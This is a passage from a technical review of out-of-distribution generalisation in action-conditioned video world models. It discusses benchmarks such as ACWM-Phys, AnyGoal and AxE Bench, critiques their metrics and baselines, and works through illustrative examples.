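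The longer rope barely changed SSIM, but a rope covers few pixels, and the error in the parts of the picture that moved rose almost fivefold. (The project page describes this as "roughly doubles", which does not match the paper's figures.) In the later frames, the predicted rope drifted away from the true shape. Reacher's SSIM did not change, but its masked error rose by 58%, though from a low level.

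Every metric got clearly worse with Robot Arm because the arm is large. The model generated a natural-looking movement, but the arm was consistently out of place.

Masked error can also understate a failure. It rose by only 20% in Pour Water, even though part of the water sometimes disappeared from the predicted video. The model predicted the robot arm's movement accurately, and the arm probably accounts for many of the moving pixels, so a wrong water level has a limited effect on the average.

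Push Cube had the oddest result: its masked error fell by about a third in unfamiliar conditions, while its ordinary error rose by 1%. The extra cubes may have caused this, because masked error is averaged over the moving pixels. If one moving cube covers 1,000 pixels with a total squared error of 20, the average is 0.020. Adding a second moving cube of the same size with an error of only 8 raises the total to 28 but lowers the average to 0.014.

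The errors may also have shifted to places where nothing should have moved. Xue and colleagues report that cubes occasionally vanished in the OOD videos. Because the weights come only from the true video, a cube that vanishes when it should have stayed still adds little to the weighted error.

Either way, the lower figure does not show that the model predicts four cubes better than three. It would help to know the error of a trivial prediction, such as repeating the first frame, on both test sets. Bakhtin and colleagues used random placements for this kind of comparison in PHYRE, but the *ACWM-Phys* results do not include one.

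### Is complexity to blame?

Xue and colleagues conclude that generalisation depends more on a task's complexity than on its type of physics. They say the model copes with simple geometry and few controls, as in Push Cube and Reacher, but struggles with many joints or with contact that deforms an object. They infer that the model relies on visual patterns instead of physical laws.

The results suggest that the type of physics doesn't determine how much error rises. Robot Arm and Reacher are both kinematics tasks, yet masked error quadrupled in one and rose by little more than half in the other. The evidence that complexity explains the difference is weaker, partly because the researchers don't measure complexity separately from the results. If complexity means how many numbers describe an action, Push Rope has only two but had the largest relative increase in masked error, while Stack Cube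 has seven and had one of the smallest. Robot Arm and Cloth Move had the largest absolute increases, which fits the complexity explanation better, but Cloth Move already had by far the highest error in familiar conditions.

The shifts also differ in size. The test rope is 11% longer than the longest training rope, whereas the amount of sand doubles and the fuller cup holds 50% more water than any in training. With only one shift per environment, a difficult task can produce the same drop in performance as a test value far from the training range. An evaluator could separate these two causes by testing several rope lengths and several amounts of sand.

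Changing the complexity within one environment is a more direct test. When Xue and colleagues added a second pusher to Push Cube, the MSE (again times 1,000) rose to 6.03 on familiar clips and 10.00 on unfamiliar ones. The two errors had been almost equal with one pusher, so the gap supports their explanation.

In Cloth Move, the researchers let the two arms move independently, so each action had eight numbers instead of three. Error on familiar clips rose from 10.67 to 12.86, but error on unfamiliar (OOD) clips fell from 23.82 to 6.92. The researchers suggest that more detailed actions give the model more information about how the cloth will move. However, the OOD error was about half the error on familiar clips, which suggests that the unfamiliar clips in this version were easier to predict.

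### How the actions enter the model

Some of the drop on Robot Arm came from the baseline's design. The standard version of ACWM-DiT uses *adaptive layer normalisation* (AdaLN), in which the action rescales and shifts each layer's activity in the same way across the whole frame. Xue and colleagues compared this with *cross-attention*, which lets the actions affect each part of the image differently.

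Cross-attention was no better in Push Cube and Push Rope, where two numbers describe an action. In Robot Arm, where an action takes seven, it reduced the MSE from 1.43 to 0.69 on in-distribution clips and from 6.56 to 4.60 on OOD clips. The difference between the two errors shrank, but the ratio of OOD to in-distribution error grew from 4.6 to 6.7.

In the eight-number version of Cloth Move, cross-attention raised the PSNR on unfamiliar clips from 22.62 to 23.27 decibels and lowered it on familiar ones. The project page reports a gain of 6.59 decibels, but most of that apparent gain comes from comparing two different sets of actions, because the starting value of 16.23 is the result for the three-number version.

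Larger models helped more on unfamiliar clips than on familiar ones. Going from 200 million to 800 million parameters reduced the Robot Arm error by 32% on unfamiliar clips and 19% on familiar ones. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, had found no consistent OOD benefit from size. The largest model's OOD error was still almost four times its in-distribution error. All these comparisons use whole-image metrics, so they don't measure how much the masked error improved.

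Pretraining on other videos might also help. *ACWM-Phys* does not test this, but *Deform360* (2026) provides a suitable test with real deformable objects. Its researchers added robot actions to Cosmos-Predict 2.5, a pretrained video generator, then trained the model on some objects and tested it on others.

### Plausible videos that contradict each other

A planner compares several possible actions, so its predictions have to agree about the physics. A model might predict one push as if the table were slippery and another as if it were rough. Each video could look right by itself. He, Ding and Yang (2026), in *OneWorld*, measured such contradictions in settings based on Push Cube, Push Rope and Pour Water:

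1. The model generates three videos from the same starting image, each with different actions.
2. The evaluators search for the simulator settings, such as friction and mass, that best reproduce each video separately. The average remaining error is $E_{\text{ind}}$.
3. They then search for a single group of settings that best reproduces all three videos, with a remaining error of $E_{\text{shared}}$.
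4. The difference, $\Delta_{\text{world}}=E_{\text{shared}}-E_{\text{ind}}$, shows how much the videos disagree about the physics.

He and colleagues trained a version of ACWM-DiT to make its predictions compatible. On average, the disagreement fell by 84%, while masked error fell by about 3%. Someone comparing the two models by masked error would have missed most of the improvement. The training requires groups of clips in which different actions start from the same state under the same hidden physics. Such groups are easy to produce in a simulator but hard to record with a real robot.

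Another approach is to check the outcome of each action. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorldOracle*, tested seven models against 335 real recordings of robots and human hands picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. Many of the recorded attempts failed. In one, the gripper missed the fruit, but a model generated a successful grasp. Duan and colleagues found that a model could reproduce the arm's motion accurately and still get the result wrong.

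### Changing one property at a time

A larger cloth looks different and moves differently, so either change could cause a failure in Cloth Move. The stable-worldmodel platform lets researchers change individual properties, which Maes and colleagues call *factors of variation*. Depending on the environment, these include colour, texture, lighting, size, mass and friction. The new value stays fixed for the whole attempt, and the score is whether the planner reaches its goal.

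The published results for single factors come from the block-pushing task Push-T, and none involves lighting, texture, mass or friction. The table gives success rates for the world models LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and PLDM. Like LeWorldModel, PLDM learns its own compressed description of the images.

| Changed property | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20% |
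| Pusher colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Pusher size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Pusher shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block size | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Block shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Target position | 32% | 18% | 4% |

Recolouring the pusher, which has no effect on the physics, lowered LeWorldModel's score by 39 percentage points, more than changing the pusher's size did. PLDM's score fell by even more with the new colour but did not fall with a new pusher shape. The scores with a changed property are all even percentages, which would fit 50 attempts each. If so, a score of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 points, and many of the differences between properties could be due to chance.

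Maes and colleagues also tested LeWorldModel with many background colours. Success stayed high with backgrounds close to the original white and with green ones, but fell sharply with red, blue and purple. The target marker is green, and they suspect the model depends on particular colour contrasts.

The size of the drops depends heavily on the baseline. *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper on the platform, listed the same DINO-WM scores beside a success rate of 94% with no properties changed. That 94% comes from attempts whose starts and goals were taken from expert demonstrations, but according to the later paper, the scores with changed properties come from attempts with starts and goals from random movements. The matching baseline is 20%, so recolouring the block lowered the success rate by only two points, rather than the 76 that the 94% baseline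 suggests.

Tests of mass and friction would raise a further difficulty, because a single image shows neither. *PhysiCalWorld* (2026) gives its model a short clip of an interaction in the test scene, from which the model computes a compact description of the physics. The researchers varied a sliding puck's mass, the table's friction and the air resistance together. In a separate test with eight unseen centres of mass, the model's descriptions were similar for neighbouring values and dissimilar for distant ones, although its training data contained no physical measurements.

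## Familiar states and actions in new combinations: the AnyGoal tests

LeWorldModel learned from recordings of an expert doing Push-T, a block-pushing task, and a planner using the model reached 84.7% of its goals in that task. Nam and colleagues then gave the model goals from Avoid-T, a task in which the pusher moves to a corner without touching the block. Success fell to 27.3%, although Avoid-T only requires steering across an empty surface. The recordings include the necessary positions and movements but seldom show the pusher heading away from the block.

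Avoid-T is part of the AnyGoal benchmark, which changes the goal but keeps the physics and the range of every value the same. A model that fails on a longer rope or a faster ball may be unable to extrapolate. In AnyGoal, as in the held-out PHYRE templates, only the combinations are new.

### Learning the expert instead of the physics

Suppose a cart moves along a track of five squares with a charging dock on square 3. An expert always drives the cart towards the dock, one square at a time, and each recording ends when the cart arrives. The cart therefore moves right from squares 1 and 2, and left from squares 4 and 5.

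A world model receives the current square and the action, and has to predict the next square. Two rules fit every recording:

- the next square is the current square plus the action, with −1 for left and +1 for right;
- the next square is one closer to the dock, whatever the action.

The second rule ignores the action, yet its training error is zero. It fails only when used to predict a left move from square 2, where it gives square 3 instead of square 1. A planner using this rule could not choose between actions, because they would all seem to lead to the same place.

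Nam and colleagues describe what such a model learns with a formula. For a finite set of actions, it reads

$$T^{\pi}(s'\mid s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a).$$

Here $T(s'\mid s,a)$ is the true probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$. The sum averages over all actions, weighting each by how often the expert chooses it. (With continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.) The result, $T^\pi$, no longer depends on a particular action and gives the probability of each next state when the expert is in control. If the expert moved right from square 2 in 90% of cases and left in 10%, $T^\pi$ would give square 3 a probability of 0.9 and square 1 a probability of 0.1.

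Occasional deviations like these help, because a model that ignores the action then makes errors in training. Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, using Four Rooms, a grid world where an agent steps forward or turns. They trained models on an expert's recordings and checked their predictions for every action in every state. With 150 recordings, the model predicted the result of the expert's most likely action almost regardless of which action it was given. With 300,000 recordings from the same expert, it responded almost perfectly to the given action.

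In their version of Push-T, however, a hundred times more expert data hardly helped. When the researchers tested the models on the movements of a weak imitation policy, the model trained on about 3,000 expert recordings correctly predicted 26.7% of the pusher's pixels, and the one trained on 300,000 predicted 27.5%. When they added 500 recordings to the smaller set, collected by a program that looked for rarely tried actions with distinguishable results, the share rose to 48.5%. Bateman and colleagues trained only one model on each dataset, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gain.

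### Checking that only the combination is new

To rule out extrapolation, Nam and colleagues compare the test and training values of each factor, such as the pusher's position or the block's angle, in three ways:

1. *Range.* At least 99% of the test values must lie between the smallest and largest training values.
2. *Mahalanobis distance.* This is a distance from the training average that allows for how widely the data spread in each direction. Its square is $d^2(x)=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, where $\mu$ is the mean of the training values and $\Sigma$ their covariance. At least 95% of the test values must be within the distance that covers 99% of the training values.
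3. *Density.* A *kernel density estimate* smooths the training values into a map of where they are common and where they are rare. At least 95% of the test values must lie where the density is above the level that only the sparsest 1% of training values fall below.

Every factor must pass all three checks, except angles, which are exempt from the range check because 359 degrees and 1 degree are only 2 degrees apart. All eight AnyGoal variants pass.

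A fourth check combines the action, the agent's state and the objects' state into one list of numbers, estimates the density of such lists in the training data, and applies the same 1% threshold. About 99% of the training cases lie above this threshold by definition, so if far fewer test cases do, the test contains many unusual combinations.

The cart shows how the checks work together. Suppose the training data contain 100 moves, 25 from each square:

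| Action | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Right | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

The test consists of moves left from square 2 and moves right from square 4. Both squares are within the training range of 1 to 5. The mean position is 3 and the variance is 2.5, so the squared distance from the mean, divided by the variance, is $1/2.5=0.4$ for squares 2 and 4, compared with 1.6 for squares 1 and 5. Each test square accounts for a quarter of the training moves and each action for half, so neither the squares nor the actions have low density in training. But the table has a zero for both combinations, so the whole test is new under the joint check.

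A move from a sixth square would fail the range check. A move away from the dock on square 3 would pass the first two checks, since 3 is the average, but it would fail the density check because no recorded move starts there.

The joint check is less reliable in the larger tasks because density estimates need far more data as the number of dimensions grows. It uses 7 numbers for Push-T but 33 for a robot arm with a peg. The result also depends on which factors are listed. In the variant Cube-Diagonal, a gripper holds a cube by opposite edges instead of opposite faces. All the listed positions and angles are familiar, but Nam and colleagues call the contact novel, and predicting how an untried grip behaves is close to extrapolation.

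### Eight new goals

The benchmark has four base tasks and eight variants, with 400 test episodes for each variant:

- In *TwoRoom*, an agent passes through a narrow opening between two rooms. In TR-Route, it follows a triangular route instead.
- *Push-T* has three variants. Besides Avoid-T, there is Stack-T, in which the block must end up across the marked T to form a plus sign, and Anti-goal, in which the pusher moves the block away from its usual target.
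- In *Insert-Peg*, a robot arm puts a peg into a slot. In Avoid-Peg, it moves around the target box without touching the peg, and in Extract-Peg it pulls the peg out and carries it elsewhere.
- In *Cube*, a gripper picks up a cube and places it. In Cube-Hop, it moves and turns without handling the cube. Cube-Diagonal uses the unusual grip.

Five world models learned only from images of the base tasks. LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and the Sensorimotor World Model (SMWM) predict compressed descriptions, and SMWM also learns to infer the action from two consecutive descriptions. DriftWorld and IRASim generate images instead.

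Nam and colleagues also trained three predictors on the simulator's true state (positions, angles and similar values). These predictors do not interpret images, so any failure must come from predicting the motion or from planning. Two are transformers that take in the action in different ways, and the third is a small generative model based on DriftWorld.

For each attempt, the planner received a starting state and a goal state from 25 steps later in the same test episode, and it had 50 steps to reach the goal. The score therefore covers only a short part of a task. In the Push-T family, both the pusher and the block had to end up near their goal positions, so knocking the block far aside in Avoid-T counted as a failure.

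The table gives success rates in per cent, rounded to whole numbers. The last column lists the three true-state predictors, ending with the generative one.

| Task | Type | LeWorldModel | SMWM | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | IRASim | True state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | Base | 89 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 76 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
| TR-Route | Free | 81 | 100 | 100 | 73 | 62 | 100 / 100 / 100 |
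| Push-T | Base | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 5 | 93 / 92 / 89 |
| Avoid-T | Free | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 100 / 99 / 99 |
| Stack-T | Contact | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 4 | 71 / 67 / 54 |
| Anti-goal | Contact | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 5 | 81 / 81 / 76 |
| Insert-Peg | Base | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 2 | 74 / 71 / 71 |
| Avoid-Peg | Free | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 35 | 92 / 89 / 81 |
| Extract-Peg | Contact | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 9 | 17 / 25 / 19 |
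| Cube | Base | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 11 | 30 / 21 / 25 |
| Cube-Hop | Free | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 6 | 95 / 58 / 79 |
| Cube-Diagonal | Contact | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 7 | 19 / 11 / 19 |

Almost all the unrounded figures are consistent with 150 attempts each. If so, the margin of error is up to 8 percentage points, and the smaller differences mean little.

### Moving freely and making contact

With the true state, success held steady or rose in every free-space variant and fell in every variant that required contact. The planner steered around the peg more often than it inserted the peg, but it pulled the peg out in at most a quarter of attempts.

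Prediction errors followed a similar pattern. In the contact variants, the two transformers' errors over five steps were between 13 and about 1,000 times as high as on the base tasks. These ratios overstate the change because the base errors were tiny. On Stack-T, one transformer's mean squared error was 476 times its Push-T value, but it rose only from 0.000005 to about 0.0024, and the model's success rate fell only from 93% to 71%. The generative predictor's error decreased on Cube-Diagonal, but its base error was roughly a thousand times as high as the transformers'.

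Cube-Hop is an exception among the free-space variants. The two transformers' errors were 14 and 30 times as high as on Cube, yet both planned much better, which can happen when many routes lead to the goal. SMWM's success rate barely changed, even though its error was 84 times as high.

All three true-state predictors learned from recordings of the same pushing experts, and each reached at least 99% of the Avoid-T goals, so the experts' habits do not by themselves prevent a model from learning how the pusher moves. LeWorldModel's failure in the opening example must therefore have something to do with the images. A familiar pusher position and a familiar block position can together make a picture that the encoder has never processed, and the encoder may then encode their positions incorrectly. SMWM's training rewards descriptions that preserve the effect of an action. Its success rate did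 not drop on Avoid-T, but on Stack-T it fell further than any other model's, from 85% to 32%.

### Better predictions and worse plans

In TwoRoom, even this problem with images should not arise. Only the agent's position changes, and the training recordings cover the positions on the new route, so each picture is familiar. All eight models predicted TR-Route more accurately than TwoRoom over 25 steps, and DriftWorld's error on TR-Route was about 1% of its error on TwoRoom. Yet DriftWorld's planning success dropped from 90% to 73%, and the success rates of LeWorldModel and IRASim also fell. The other two image models stayed at 100%.

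Nam and colleagues suspect that the learned descriptions distort distances, so the planner may pick the wrong candidate even when every prediction is accurate. This explanation doesn't apply directly to DriftWorld, whose planner compares pixels, but pixel error is also a poor measure of distance once objects no longer overlap.

### Does the model respond to the action?

To look for the shortcut directly, Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, swapped the action, and measured how much LeWorldModel's internal activity changed. Their *action sensitivity* is

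$$S_\theta(s)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_{cf}|}\sum_{a'\in\mathcal{A}_{cf}}\left\|\phi_\theta(s,a)-\phi_\theta(s,a')\right\|_2,$$

where $a$ is the recorded action, $\mathcal{A}_{cf}$ is a fixed set of alternatives and $\phi_\theta$ is the model's activity. In TwoRoom, the alternatives are nine movements: eight directions and standing still. A model that ignores the action scores zero.

In all four base tasks, sensitivity was lower in states where the expert had little choice given its goal. In TwoRoom, for example, the expert tends to head for the narrow opening. This pattern is expected if the model partly predicts the expert's behaviour.

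Nam and colleagues point out that a low score does not mean the prediction is wrong. An agent pressed into a corner stays put under several different commands, so an accurate model should predict the same outcome for all of them. Comparing each score with the change the simulator produces for the same actions would distinguish such cases from the shortcut. The measurements also do not show that the less sensitive states are where planning fails.

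### When familiar parts are enough

Although a few thousand recordings cannot cover every combination, they may not have to. Nam and colleagues give a condition under which a model can handle new combinations without extrapolating. They divide the state into factors and assume that each factor's next value depends on only a few inputs:

$$z_{k,t+1}=T_{k,r}(u_{k,t}).$$

Here $z_k$ is one factor, $u_k$ contains the inputs that affect it, and $r$ is the kind of interaction, such as free movement, contact or grasping. The whole combination may be new, as long as each $u_k$ stays within its training support for that kind of interaction.

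When the pusher in Push-T moves freely, its next position depends on its current position and its movement, not on the block's location. The block lies to the left of the pusher in some recordings and to the right in others, so the data show the pusher leaving the same spot in both directions. Moving away from the block is then a new combination of pusher position, movement and block location, but that position and movement have occurred together before. This may be why the true-state predictors did so well on Avoid-T.

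When the pusher touches a block, the block's next position depends on the point of contact, the block's orientation and the pusher's movement, so the data have to cover many more combinations than they would without contact.

The cart fails the condition even without contact. The dock never moves, so no recording pairs square 2 with a move to the left. A model could still get this case right if it could only predict a weighted sum of the square and the action plus a constant. The four recorded kinds of move would then leave a single solution, the square plus the action. Neural networks have no such restriction unless their designers build one in.

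Nam and colleagues prove that, under their condition, the total error is at most $\sqrt{\sum_k \epsilon_{k,r}^2}$, where $\epsilon_{k,r}$ is the largest error for factor $k$ within its training support. The proof assumes the model already uses the right inputs and the right rule for each factor. Training a model to do this from expert recordings remains an open problem.

### Predicting where a model will go wrong

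The AnyGoal checks compare two known sets of recordings, but a working robot would need a warning from the model itself. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) looked for such warnings in a world model with 350 million parameters. They trained it on 200 simulated tasks and held out another 10. The full collection contains 427 hours of video.

By *hallucination* they mean a prediction that looks plausible but departs from what really happens. They distinguish three forms:

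- The image encoder can misread the scene before any prediction begins. Given an unfamiliar maze, for instance, it may put the agent in the right place but draw the walls of a maze from training.
- The model can ignore the action. To detect this, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions among different clips and divide the resulting error by the normal error. If the ratio is below 1.1, they count the action as ignored.
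- A long rollout can drift into impossible events, such as a ball in the game Pong jumping back into play after a point.

The researchers tested three warning signs that can be measured without knowing the true outcome. The first is how much a predicted description changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again. The second is how much the prediction changes during the final denoising steps, and the third is how much predictions from different random noise differ. They divided each measure by the typical amount of motion in the scene. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each had a rank correlation of about −0.8 with the quality of the rollout.

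The signs also identified the tasks where the model ignored actions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the amount of motion alone. They scored 0.92 to 0.94 at identifying rollouts no better than repeating the last frame, but added little because motion alone scored 0.93.

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination is primarily a problem of data coverage. One piece of evidence is that the model used actions more when they sampled all tasks equally instead of favouring tasks with long recordings. After the same amount of extra training, the shuffle ratio rose by 0.29 with equal sampling for both the encoder and the prediction network, and by 0.02 with equal sampling for the encoder only.

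They then collected 50 recordings of each held-out task and continued training. Before this, the average planning score on these tasks was 0.28, compared with 0.12 for random actions. It rose to 0.36 with expert recordings and to 0.33 with recordings guided by the model's own warning signs. With recordings of random actions, predictions improved greatly but the planning score fell to 0.23. The scores come from three attempts per task. The planner also starts its search from the output of an imitation policy, so the recordings may have affected planning through that policy as well as through the world model.

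Sampling some recordings more often cannot help with actions that nobody recorded. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) uses the ratio of how often an action should count to how often it occurs in the data. If the expert moved the cart left in one of every 50 visits to square 2, a weight of 25 would give that move as much influence as if both actions were equally common. If the expert never moved left there, no weight is large enough, and someone has to drive the cart left and record the result.

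Kim and colleagues use these ratios, together with an estimate of the model's error, to decide which of a planner's choices to trust. A choice's *regret* is how much worse it is than the best available action, measured on the task's scale. In a simulated pushing task, average regret was 0.06 for the choices that passed their test and 0.38 for the others. The visual quality of the predicted videos did not distinguish good choices from bad ones.

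## Changed conditions in everyday scenes: comparing video generators in pairs

Nam and colleagues had all the training recordings, so they could check that only the combinations in AnyGoal were new. Nobody outside the companies can do this for commercial video generators such as Kling, Seedance and Veo, because their developers do not disclose the training videos. Even an unusual subject, such as a marker pen wrapped in a towel, could easily appear in a collection of internet videos.

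Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, use "out-of-distribution" loosely, for events that depart from everyday routine. They stopped 1,487 videos of accidents and cooking mistakes at the moment the mishap became unavoidable, and had video generators continue them. Without a written hint of the mishap, the generators tended to return the scene to a routine action.

Evaluators can also film a task twice, with something changed the second time, and compare how well a model generates each version. A lower score on the changed version shows that the model is sensitive to the change, whether or not its training data contained either version. If the score doesn't drop, the comparison can't show whether the model has a general ability or its training data covered both versions.

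### Marker pens, towels and robot arms

In *AxE*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this design to test twenty video generators. In one task, a person moves a marker while keeping it wrapped in a towel. In the variants, the person takes the marker out, or the wrapping is paper, or both.

The benchmark, AxE Bench, has 1,103 recordings. In 939 of them, people handle everyday objects in front of a fixed, handheld or head-mounted camera. The other 164 show simulated robots. Xu and colleagues grouped the recordings into 981 pairs of an original and a variant, and sorted the changes into eight factors:

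- On the side of the *agent*, they changed who or what acts (embodiment), the action and its goal (action semantics), the size or direction of the movement (spatial), and the order or repetition of steps (temporal).
- On the side of the *environment*, they changed which objects are present (objects), how these are arranged at the start (initial state), physical conditions such as friction or mass (dynamics), and the camera's position or movement (observation).

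Thirteen of the models received the first frame of a recording and a text prompt. The other seven also received the camera's path.

### Turning a video into a list of events

Xu and colleagues compare events instead of pixels. They produce a timeline for every video, real or generated:

1. A vision-language model watches the video and drafts a list of events, each with a start time, an end time and a description. It also lists doubtful points, such as whether a hand has fully left the picture.
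2. For each doubtful point, a segmentation program finds the object in question and tracks it through the relevant frames.
3. The vision-language model uses these tracked images to correct its draft.

A program then compares the generated timeline with the real recording's. Two events match in time if the period they share is at least half of the total period they cover. For each such pair, a language model judges whether the two descriptions agree on the object, action, direction and outcome.

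Suppose the real recording shows a hand reaching for a cup (0 to 2 seconds), lifting it (2 to 4) and putting it on a shelf (4 to 6). In the generated video, the hand reaches for the cup (0 to 2), lifts it (2 to 4.5), puts it on the floor (4.5 to 6) and then waves (6 to 8). The first three generated events match the real ones in time, and the first two also match in description.

- *Timing* is twice the number of time matches divided by the total number of events in both timelines: $2\times3/(3+4)=0.857$, or 85.7 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100.
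- *Content* is the share of time matches whose descriptions agree: $2/3$, or 66.7.
- *Fidelity* is calculated like Timing, but counts only events that match in both time and description: $2\times2/(3+4)=0.571$, or 57.1.

To compare the two halves of a pair, Xu and colleagues define

$$\text{Stability}=1-\frac{\sum_i|f(v_i)-f(o_i)|}{\sum_i\left(f(v_i)+f(o_i)\right)},$$

where $f(o_i)$ is the Fidelity of the video generated for the original in pair $i$, and $f(v_i)$ is the Fidelity of the one generated for the variant. If a model scores 20 on one original and 10 on its variant, and 10 on both halves of another pair, the differences add up to 10 and the scores to 50. Stability is then $1-10/50=0.8$. The *AxE Score* is Fidelity multiplied by Stability.

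### Results for twenty models

The table shows nine of the twenty models. AlayaWorld and Evoke are the two that received a camera path.

| Model | Fidelity | Timing | Content | Stability | AxE Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 3.0 | 13.01 | 49.71 | 26.16 | 0.55 | 7.10 |
| HappyHorse 1.1 | 12.55 | 52.92 | 23.72 | 0.54 | 6.79 |
| Kling 4.0 | 12.26 | 49.92 | 24.56 | 0.49 | 5.98 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 12.22 | 52.26 | 23.38 | 0.42 | 5.12 |
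| MiniMax H3 | 10.06 | 52.04 | 19.30 | 0.39 | 3.97 |
| LTX-2.5 | 5.59 | 41.06 | 13.61 | 0.35 | 1.93 |
| AlayaWorld | 4.45 | 32.32 | 13.78 | 0.24 | 1.09 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 1.48 | 42.19 | 3.52 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Evoke | 0.84 | 44.57 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Wan 3.0 had the highest Fidelity, Stability and AxE Score of all twenty models. The first four models in the table are commercial, and MiniMax H3 was the best open model. Typical failures included a marker that turned into a second spoon and a hand that touched every block in a row when it should have pushed only the first.

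Every model scored far higher on Timing than on Content. Xu and colleagues conclude that the models put events at roughly the right times but usually show the wrong thing. But the Timing score is partly a matter of chance. Two six-second clips that each divide into three equal events get a perfect Timing score whatever they show. Scoring each generated video against the recording of an unrelated task would show how much of the 50 points a model gets by chance.

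The event scores agree fairly well with human judgement. On 578 pairs of events, the language model and human judges agreed 87% of the time about whether two descriptions matched. People also compared videos from the nine open models that use no camera path, choosing the one closer to the real recording. Their ranking of the models correlated at 0.90 with the Fidelity ranking, whereas none of the usual measures of image quality, smoothness or physical plausibility exceeded 0.44. This comparison did not include the four commercial models, whose Fidelity scores lie within a point of each other, and did not test Stability.

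### What low Stability means

Stability is the same whether the score rises or falls between the original and its variant. If the model in the worked example had scored 10 on the first original and 20 on its variant, the result would still be 0.8. The models' average scores on originals and variants were close, and the largest gap among the twenty was Seedance 2.5's, at 3.2 points. Yet its Fidelity was about 12 on both originals and variants, so its Stability of 0.42 implies that the two scores in a pair typically differed by about 14 points. Most of these differences must have cancelled out in the averages, with the variant scoring higher in some pairs and lower in others.

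Some of this variation may be random and unrelated to the changed condition. Suppose a model gets 30% of videos right at random, and every correct video earns the same score. Both videos are right in 9% of pairs, and only one is right in 42%. Stability is then 0.3, even though changing the condition had no effect. In this simple case Stability always equals the success rate, so multiplying Fidelity by Stability penalises the same weakness twice. Evaluators could measure the random part by generating each original video twice from different starting noise and calculating Stability between the two runs.

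The 981 pairs also share only 144 originals, so one lucky or unlucky video affects about seven pairs on average.

Stability means very little for models at the bottom of the table. Evoke has the same Stability as Seedance 2.5, 0.42, but its Fidelity is only 0.84. Pairs in which both videos score zero add nothing to either sum, so Evoke's Stability depends on the few pairs in which it got anything right. A model that failed completely on 980 pairs and scored 50 on both videos in the remaining pair would have a perfect Stability of 1. Xu and colleagues recognise this problem and do not interpret Evoke's figure. Multiplying Stability by Fidelity keeps such models at the bottom of the AxE Score ranking.

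### One recording, many possible futures

Fidelity compares a generated video with a single recording, but the same first frame and prompt can allow several correct continuations. For example, a recording might show a person opening a jar from 0 to 4 seconds and pouring out its contents from 4 to 8. If a model shows both actions correctly but twice as fast, they occur at 0 to 2 and 2 to 4 seconds. The first event barely counts as a match and the second does not match, so Fidelity is 50.

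Xu and colleagues also adapted WBench, a benchmark in which models follow a series of instructions, to make WBench-plus. WBench-plus has no real recordings for models to reproduce, so they scored the generated events against the instructions. Kling 4.0 scored 65.89 for Content, compared with 24.56 on AxE Bench, and 27.80 for Fidelity, compared with 12.26. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but part of the low Fidelity on AxE Bench probably comes from having to reproduce one particular performance. The ranking also changed. Wan2.2-Fun-Camera scored only 2.69 for Fidelity on AxE Bench but had the highest Fidelity on WBench-plus, at 34.35. The highest Stability on WBench-plus was 0.67.

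When chance decides the outcome, evaluators can generate many videos from the same input and count the results. Pu, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) did this in *PAWBench* with eleven models and 50 scenes, including coin tosses and spinning wheels, with 50 videos per scene. They knew the correct probabilities for 25 scenes. They scored a model by adding up the absolute differences between its frequencies and these probabilities, halving the sum and multiplying by 100, so lower is better. A model that shows heads in 70% of tosses scores 20. A fair coin would score between 5 and 6 on average, because 50 tosses rarely split evenly. The best model, Cosmos 3 Super, averaged 20.5 over the scenes in which enough of its videos had a readable result.

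Pu and colleagues also changed some scenes in ways that should affect the probabilities of the outcomes, and others in ways that should not. When they tilted a pencil that was about to fall, the models' outcomes shifted too little or in the wrong direction. The outcomes also shifted when they added irrelevant text to a picture of a Galton board, in which balls drop through rows of pegs, although nothing physical had changed.

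### Which changes cause trouble

Xu and colleagues report how many AxE pairs involve particular factors, but they do not break down the scores by factor. The initial state changes in 637 pairs, the observation in 559, the action semantics in 414, the embodiment in 16 and the dynamics in 10. These five counts alone total 1,636, so an average pair changes at least 1.7 factors, and a drop in score often has more than one possible cause. The ten dynamics pairs are far too few to show how well models handle altered friction or mass.

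Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) report results by factor in *What-If World*. They took real images of driving scenes and robot arms and wrote 319 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair differ in one physical detail, such as whether a car brakes gently or hard, and neither reveals the outcome. A vision-language model then judged whether the two videos ended differently in the way physics predicts. The table shows how often they did, averaged over nine video generators.

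| Changed detail | Correct difference in outcome |
|---|---|
| Force or degree | 40.4% |
| Where the action is applied | 30.9% |
| Material or medium | 23.9% |
| Position of obstacles | 15.5% |
| Timing of actions | 15.3% |
| Surface friction | 14.2% |

Cai and colleagues suggest that models do best when the change has an obvious effect, such as a sudden burst of speed, and worst when it involves something that can't be seen in the first image. The figure for changes in an object's mass was just 7.4%.

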